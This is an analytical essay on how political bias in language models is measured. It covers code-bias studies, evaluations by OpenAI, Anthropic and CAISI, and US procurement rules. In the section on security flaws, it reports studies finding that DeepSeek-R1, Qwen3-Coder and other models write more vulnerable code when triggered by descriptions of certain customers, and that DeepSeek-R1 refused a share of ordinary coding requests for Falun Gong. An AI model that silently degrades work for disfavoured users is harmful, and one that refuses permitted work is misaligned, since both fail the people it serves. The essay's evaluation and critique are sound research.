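Party labels can bias how both people and language models rate political texts. In a 2018 experiment, human coders rated statements attributed to different Austrian parties. They were more likely to rate a statement positively if it was labeled as coming from the Greens, and negatively if it was labeled as coming from the far-right FPÖ. Labels of centrist parties had no effect. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) repeated the experiment with language models, giving each model 200 statements with each of four party labels and with no label. The labels affected the models' ratings too. Evaluators should therefore remove party names from texts before people or models rate them, unless the name is part of the text's argument.

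Removing names does not ensure that raters use the scale the same way in two languages. Lim and Röttger measured agreement within each language using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It was 0.77 for English texts and 0.76 for Chinese ones. Both figures could be high even if all the Chinese raters called a text "mostly pro" where the English raters would call its translation "neutral".

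In a better test, bilingual raters would each label a random mix of originals and translations, and no rater would see both versions of a text. The evaluator could then check whether texts get the same label in both languages. Recruiting raters from the left and the right would also show whether labels depend on the rater's politics. If they do, there is no single human standard for testing the judge, and the evaluator should report how the results differ between the two groups.

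### Social bias in programs

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for programming. The paper reports that certain prompts made Codex write racist and other harmful code comments, and that the structure of its code could reflect stereotypes about characteristics such as gender, race and class.

Later studies focus on programs that make decisions about people. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), Sun, Chen and colleagues had nine models write functions that score job applicants, college applicants and patients. A function counts as biased if it gives different scores to people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, for example by adding a point when the applicant is male. On average, 64 percent of the functions were biased when the models wrote code directly and 40 percent when they reasoned first. Sun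 and colleagues cite an earlier study in which up to 49.1 percent of functions were biased. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar measure of how common biased functions are.

Fairer decisions may not fully explain the lower rate with reasoning. Average code quality also fell, from 0.72 to 0.59 on a 0-to-1 scale. The scoring method searches the code for rules that treat groups differently, so a function that fails to implement any rule counts as unbiased.

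These rates don't show whether the bias leans left or right. By this definition, a function that gives extra points to college applicants from poor families is biased, and so is a function that favors applicants from rich families. Supporters of redistribution would probably object only to the second. The scoring method extracts how many points each group gets, so a researcher could also use it to measure the direction of the bias.

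### Security flaws for politically sensitive customers

Politics could also affect how well a model works for different customers. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested this with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave the model 50 programming tasks and described the customer in 121 different ways, for example as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the security of the code.

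Without a description, 19 percent of the programs were vulnerable. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2 percent. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 percent.

Each description had 250 responses. If the baseline also had 250 and all responses were independent, the difference has a standard error of

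√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.038

The result would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison (p ≈ 0.03). But with 120 descriptions to compare with the baseline, three or four would differ at least this clearly by chance even if none had any effect. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code for customers associated with Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Publishing the rates for all 121 descriptions would show whether the rate rises consistently across many descriptions of the same group, which would be much stronger evidence than a single figure.

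A judge model scored the security of the programs. One human analyst checked 85 of them and found the judge 91 percent accurate. That is less than one program per description, too few to tell whether the judge was stricter with some customers. Suppose 15 percent of the programs are vulnerable for every customer and the judge catches 90 percent of those. If it also wrongly flags 6.5 percent of the secure programs at baseline, it reports 19 percent as vulnerable. If it wrongly flags 16.1 percent of the secure programs for Tibet, it reports 27.2 percent, although the code is equally secure. Replacing place names in the code with neutral ones before scoring would be a simple way to check for this.

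The experiment also includes no remote, politically uncontroversial region, such as Bhutan, to compare with Tibet. Without one, it is hard to tell whether DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code because Tibet is politically sensitive or because an industrial control system there is an unusual subject.

Refusals are clearer evidence of political behaviour than code security is. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes planned the program in detail before refusing. Counting refusals also requires much less judgement than rating a program's security.

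In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code using innocuous trigger words*, the forum user gersonkroiz independently tried to repeat CrowdStrike's experiment. He or she compared two sensitive descriptions with a control on 20 tasks, with five runs each, and saw no noticeable difference. There was also none with a yes-or-no judge, or on a set of 282 tasks graded without a judge model. In one of the experiments, 85 percent of the baseline programs were vulnerable, compared with 19 percent in CrowdStrike's, so the tasks or the scoring must have been very different.

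The failed attempt is also weak evidence against an effect, because with 100 responses per description it had only about a 28 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 19 to 27.2 percent. Raising that chance to 80 percent would require about 410 responses per description.

More recent tests show similar effects in other models. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) found that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user seemed to work for the US government. One produced 130 percent more vulnerabilities. The only American model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, did not show this effect. Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials, but one American model is too few to attribute the difference to the developer's country. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US Contractor* (Arghire, 2026) reports that code by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19 percent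 more likely to be hackable when the model was told the customer was an American defence contractor.

Together, these results make it more plausible that some models write worse code for some customers. But CrowdStrike sells security products and Booz Allen is a defence contractor, so both have a commercial interest in such findings. A replication by researchers with no such interest, using published prompts and several judges, would be more convincing.

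### Political opinions in code comments

No published study appears to have measured the political stance of code comments. The Codex paper looked at harmful comments, not political stance, and Sun and colleagues' scoring method ignores comments.

Such a study would be difficult because ordinary comments rarely have anything to do with politics. If a comment without a political opinion scores 0, the average is

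average score = share of comments with a stance × average stance of those comments

Suppose one code comment in a thousand expresses a political opinion, and all of these opinions are on the far left, at −1. The average over all comments would be −0.001, which no realistic test could distinguish from the 0 of a model with no political lean. A neutral average would therefore be almost no evidence about the model's politics. Nobody seems to have measured the real share of comments that express a political opinion. Zu's figure of 3.9 percent covers conversations on every subject and counts users' messages, so it cannot be used as an estimate of that share.

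An evaluator should publish the two parts of the formula separately. The share of comments with a stance shows how often users encounter political opinions in code. The average stance shows which way those opinions lean, but if one comment in a thousand has a stance, an evaluator would need about 100,000 comments to find a hundred to average.

Bias in code would be faster to find by testing models on programs that calculate welfare benefits, set rents or check voter registrations, where political judgements are more likely to appear. A comment saying that a function applies the minimum wage only describes the code, while one saying that it protects workers from exploitation also defends the policy. Variable names such as "illegal_alien" and "undocumented_migrant" can also express a judgement. The results would show how a model writes about politics in code when the subject comes up, but not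 how often it comes up in everyday programming.

The program itself can also contain a political choice. An evaluator could ask for a function that ranks applicants for public housing, but not specify how much weight to give to income, employment, family size or years of local residence. The model would have to choose the weights, and political scientists could decide beforehand which choices count as left-wing or right-wing. This would measure a political position directly from the code, which neither a vulnerability rate nor a count of biased functions can do.

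### When essays and code show the same bias

Suppose a Chinese model writes essays that defend China's control over Tibet and also writes less secure code for Tibetan customers. These results alone don't justify describing both as one pro-government bias, because the two tests have no items or units in common. The essays are scored for stance on a scale from 1 to 5, and the code is scored by the percentage of programs with security flaws. Rescaling the scores would not give them a common unit.

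Examiners can sometimes put two exams with no common questions on one scale by giving both to the same students. This assumes that the students' ability is the same in both exams. An evaluator can likewise give the same models both essay and coding tasks, but linking the scales this way would assume that a model's bias is equally strong in essays and code, which is what the evaluator wants to find out.

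A more promising approach is to use the same political subjects in both tasks. CrowdStrike's descriptions and Lim and Röttger's issues both include Tibet, Taiwan, Hong Kong, the Uyghurs and the South China Sea. For each subject, an evaluator could measure how strongly a model's essays support the Chinese government's position and how much less secure its code is than the code it writes for an ordinary customer. If both reflect the same bias, the code should be least secure for the subjects on which the essays support the government most strongly.

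Five subjects are too few to test for a correlation, because it would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5 percent level. With 40 subjects, a correlation of about 0.31 would be enough. The list should include places that are as unfamiliar as Tibet but not controversial in China, to separate the effect of politics from that of unfamiliarity.

The evaluator should also check whether models that write more pro-government essays show larger gaps in code vulnerability rates. The evaluator should compare gaps instead of overall rates because a weak model writes insecure code for everyone. The multitrait-multimethod approach also requires essay stance to correlate more strongly with these gaps than with an unrelated weakness, such as insecure code for very long requests.

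Even a strong correlation could have another cause. For example, a developer that takes little care with political training might also take little care with secure programming for foreign customers. An experiment would be more informative, like the one in which Weeber and colleagues trained models in English and tested them in other languages. Researchers could train a model to write balanced essays about Tibet, with no code in the training data, and then repeat the programming tasks. They would also train a second copy on essays about an unrelated subject, to check whether any additional training changes the code.

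If the security gap for Tibetan customers shrinks only in the copy that learned to write balanced essays, the essay bias and the security gap probably share a cause. That would also support CrowdStrike's suggestion that training a model to follow the Communist Party's values may have accidentally taught it negative associations with certain groups. If the gap stays the same, correcting the essays will not make the code safer, and the developer will have to fix the two problems separately.

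Even if bias in essays and bias in code had the same cause, the results would not be on one scale. Researchers might find, for example, that a one-point shift in essay stance goes along with a change of three percentage points in the vulnerability rate. They could then predict one from the other for similar models and tasks, but insecure software and one-sided essays would still cause different kinds of harm.

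## How developers and governments measure political bias

Developers use political bias tests to train their models, and the US government now asks for such tests when it buys models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of how objective ChatGPT's answers are. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares how well models help opposing political sides. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tests whether models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives.

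| | OpenAI | Anthropic | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Objectivity | Even-handedness | Agreement with CCP narratives |
| Task | About 500 questions on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics | Open questions |
| Languages | US English | English, mostly on US politics | English and Chinese, later also Spanish and Arabic |
| Scoring | By GPT-5 thinking | By Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Against a list of CCP talking points |
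| Breakdown of results | By slant of the question and type of bias | None by topic or task type | By language |

### What counts as unbiased

OpenAI wrote five questions on each topic. One is neutral, two lean mildly left or right, and two are emotionally charged, such as a question that describes immigration as an invasion. The grader rates each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

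The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than OpenAI's earlier models. The company reports worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Charged liberal questions raised the scores more than charged conservative ones, but the questions on a topic differ in content as well as slant, so content may explain part of this difference.

A percentage reduction is hard to interpret unless zero is a realistic target. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity don't score zero. If they scored 0.05, a 30 percent reduction from 0.107 to 0.075 would close more than half of the gap to the reference answers.

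Anthropic tests models by requesting the same kind of help from two opposing positions, for example an essay in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and one in favour of Republican policy. A grader then judges whether one response is better or both are similarly helpful. A pair of responses counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least about 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 Maverick 66.

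The two tests could rank the same models in opposite orders even if both worked correctly. A model that amplifies every user's slant, left or right, would score as almost perfectly even-handed in Anthropic's test and clearly biased in OpenAI's. The published results cannot show how often the tests disagree this way, because OpenAI compared only its own models and GPT-5 is the only model both companies tested.

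Neither overall score shows whether a model leans left or right. A model that helps the left more in 5 percent of pairs scores 95 percent, the same as one that helps the right more in 5 percent. Anthropic could calculate the direction from its existing data by subtracting the share of pairs with a better left-wing response from the share with a better right-wing response.

A model can therefore score better on OpenAI's test without moving towards the political centre. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that on the English Political Compass, GPT-5.2 had almost the same economic position as GPT-4o and was slightly more libertarian. A commenter on the forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* also places GPT-5.6 further left than GPT-4o on a similar test, and argues that forced answers to short statements bring out tendencies that a model may compensate for in a real conversation.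 If so, the results from OpenAI's test and from these questionnaires can both be right, and a developer who cares about conversations has good reason to prefer OpenAI's approach.

Users may judge those conversations differently from an automated grader. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Perceived slant is a separate construct, since an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who disagrees with it, but it matters to a company that wants people with different politics to trust its product.

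### How much depends on the grader

Both companies used one of their own models as the grader, and each grader also scored its own answers. Anthropic checked its results by having GPT-5 grade responses to 250 prompts. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human raters in a similar evaluation.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most pairs are even-handed. Two graders that each labelled 90 percent of pairs even-handed at random would agree on

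0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent

of them. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical documentation for the test, also gives Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement. It was 0.55 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.76 for two Claude models.

The overall scores that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the models as graders correlated at 0.86. If this correlation covers the six models in the main results, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to almost 1. The graders probably agree that some models are more even-handed than others, but there are too few data to show that they would rank models with similar scores in the same order.

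The graders disagreed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one response was polite and neutral but did not do what the user asked, or in which one side got a noticeably better argument. Claude marked these pairs as uneven. The graders had the same instructions but seem to have applied them differently.

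Anthropic also measures how often responses acknowledge opposing views. In the main results, a response counted if Claude, acting as grader, assigned a probability of at least about 0.5 that it did so. Anthropic had to lower the cut-off to 0.1 to match GPT-5's judgements. The share of responses that count therefore depends heavily on the grader and the cut-off, even if the order of the models is more stable. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on this measure from 28 to 35 percent, which moved it from below Llama 4 (31 percent) and Grok 4 (34 percent) to above both.

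The models also ran under different conditions. Claude, Grok and Llama had system prompts, which are instructions that a developer adds before a conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can noticeably affect the results. The five-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 therefore does not show which model would be more even-handed with the same instructions.

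These checks cover only English. OpenAI writes that early results show the same main types of bias across regions and suggest that its framework works globally, but gives no figures. Even if the same five faults occur everywhere, this would be closest to configural invariance, which does not justify comparing scores. Neither company has shown that its questions work the same way in another language or that its grader is equally strict there. The judge models that Zhou and colleagues tested were not equally strict across languages.

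Anthropic has assessed political bias in each new model since February 2025, initially by hand. Its June 2026 system card, a document that developers publish with a new model, has separate sections on even-handedness and election integrity. To compare results from different years, Anthropic would have to run the same version of the test on the old and new models, with the same grader and equivalent system prompts.

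### Averaging over different tasks

Anthropic's nine task types include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. All pairs count equally towards the overall percentage.

In the following invented example, two models have the same average across equal numbers of essays and short factual answers. Each percentage is the share of even-handed pairs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
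| Essays | 98% | 80% |
| Short answers | 80% | 98% |
| Average, equal numbers of each | 89% | 89% |
| Average, two essays for every short answer | 92% | 86% |
| Average, weighted by what users ask for | 83% | 95% |

The last row uses Zu's figures for political messages, in which short answers make up 83 percent of requests for information and writing help combined. The models' behaviour is the same in every row, but which one scores higher depends on the mix of tasks. A newspaper that wants help with opinion pieces would do better with model A, and a library that answers factual questions would do better with model B. The equal average of 89 percent would not help either of them choose.

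A score of 80 percent on essays may not mean the same thing as 80 percent on short answers, because the grading criteria differ. Anthropic's grader compares arguments on evidence and persuasiveness; creative writing on originality, execution and ability to engage the reader; and explanations on completeness, clarity and accuracy. If the grader detects missing evidence more easily than a lack of originality, arguments will score lower than stories even when a model treats the two political sides equally in each.

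An evaluator could test for this by giving the grader pairs of responses with a known difference in quality. For example, people could write equally good responses for both sides, then weaken one in each pair until independent raters see the same loss of quality in every task type. If the grader detects 90 percent of the weakened essays but only 60 percent of the weakened stories, its results for essays and stories are not directly comparable.

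Pooling can also hide political bias among answers that have nothing to do with politics. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses are about other subjects. If 3.3 percent of them were political, which is the share Zu found for conversations on public ChatGPT services, the upper limit would be

0.01 / 3.3 = 0.3 percent

of political responses, or about one in 330. That is still a low rate, but it is 30 times the published one. The two populations of conversations may differ, so OpenAI could give a more useful figure by publishing the rate for political responses directly.

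### Chinese narratives by language

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives. The test for these narratives used 190 open questions in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated them at a rate of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese.

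In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the CCP talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its average over English and Chinese would be 16.5 percent. If the Spanish and Arabic scores are close to zero, adding them would lower the average to about 8 percent with no change in the model's behaviour. CAISI avoided this problem by publishing a score for each language.

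A separate test adds evidence that models' political answers differ by language. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked models hundreds of open-ended questions in five language versions for Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, but the differences were much larger for Chinese models.

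If the translation or the grader shifted all Chinese-language scores by the same amount, Chinese and American models would show the same difference between languages. The extra difference in Chinese models therefore probably comes mainly from their behaviour. This argument is weaker if the grader makes more mistakes on the kinds of answers Chinese models give, for example because those answers are harder to classify.

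Ozerov also found that the results depend on how people use a model. Models generally gave less pro-China answers when the system prompt placed them at a company in the United States. Chinese models also tended to be less pro-China when they ran inside coding-agent software. Forcing yes-or-no answers changed the results, sometimes substantially, and made models more likely to reason about which answer they were expected to give. An American agency that wants to know how a Chinese model would behave in the agency's own software should therefore test the model in that software.

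How refusals are counted can also change a model's score. CAISI describes its score as a measure of censorship, but it is the share of talking points a model agrees with. A model that refused to discuss Tibet would therefore agree with none of the talking points about it and look uncensored. Ozerov's published charts let readers count refusals as neutral (0), count them as fully pro-China (+1) or leave them out. A model that averages +0.6 on half of the questions and refuses the rest would score +0.3, +0.8 or +0.6 respectively.

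CAISI warns that the Kimi scores are not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report, because it had expanded the set of questions and the list of narratives. It could compare the models on only the questions that both versions share, after rescoring the old answers with the new list.

CAISI already uses item response theory for other comparisons. In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI fitted a one-parameter model to results from 35 language models on 16 capability benchmarks, weighting five subject areas equally. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the same approach. Neither evaluation reports a test of political narratives. Applying the method to such a test would require more than new data, because the one-parameter model assumes that every question separates language models equally well and has the same difficulty in every language.

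### Rules for government purchases

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out how US agencies should apply President Trump's executive order against "woke AI". Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. His memo requires new contracts for language models to include two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

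Vendors must provide basic documentation, including a usage policy and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also request the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. Vought expects comparisons across languages to be necessary "in some instances". He sets no metric or pass mark. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) implements the memo through a contract clause. Contractors must test for systematic bias with government-approved prompts, using prompt pairs where feasible, and confirm every year that the system still complies. The department can withhold payment or end the contract if a contractor does not fix a violation. The clause sets no numerical limit on bias.

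The two documents also define neutrality differently. Vought's memo prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The department's clause prohibits a system from systematically favouring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default, whatever the developer intended. Testing outputs can provide evidence of systematic favouritism, but it cannot show whether the developer intended it. The same 89 percent result on a prompt-pair test could therefore be evidence that a system violates the clause without showing that the developer violated the memo's underlying principle.

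Vought allows agencies to use vendors' disclosures when they choose between offers, which is risky if each vendor supplies its own test. An agency cannot compare 0.1 on OpenAI's scale with 95 percent on Anthropic's, and two vendors that both report "prompt pairs" may have used different topics, system prompts and graders. The department's government-approved prompts could partly solve this if every vendor has to use the same ones. The department would also need to score all the responses itself or specify the grader.

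### When a pass mark is enough

Developers and agencies do not always need to compare scores. Suppose an agency buys an assistant that answers questions about energy subsidies in English, and wants fewer than 1 percent of the answers to favour a party. The agency can collect realistic questions, run them in the finished product and have people with different politics check the answers. If none of the answers to 300 randomly chosen questions favours a party, the agency can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, because a rate of 1 percent would produce that result only about 5 percent of the time.

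This test does not require measurement invariance. The questions only have to represent the product's actual use, and the raters have to recognise a violation. It does not matter whether the same questions would work in Spanish, whether essays belong on the same scale or whether the model would rank differently on another questionnaire. Vought similarly takes use into account, noting that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

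The measure must be invariant across languages if the agency applies the same pass mark to a Spanish version. A judge model that misses half the violations in Spanish but only a tenth in English would let a worse product pass in Spanish. The agency could avoid this by having people validate a separate cut-off for each language.

The yearly checks in the Department of Energy's clause are also comparisons if the department uses them to decide whether a system has become more biased. If the grader has changed since the previous year, the contractor should rescore the old responses with the new grader. Suppose the old grader found violations in 1 percent of last year's responses, and the new one finds them in 3 percent of this year's. If the new grader also finds them in 3 percent of last year's responses, the increase comes from the change of grader, and the contractor has no reason to retrain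 the model.
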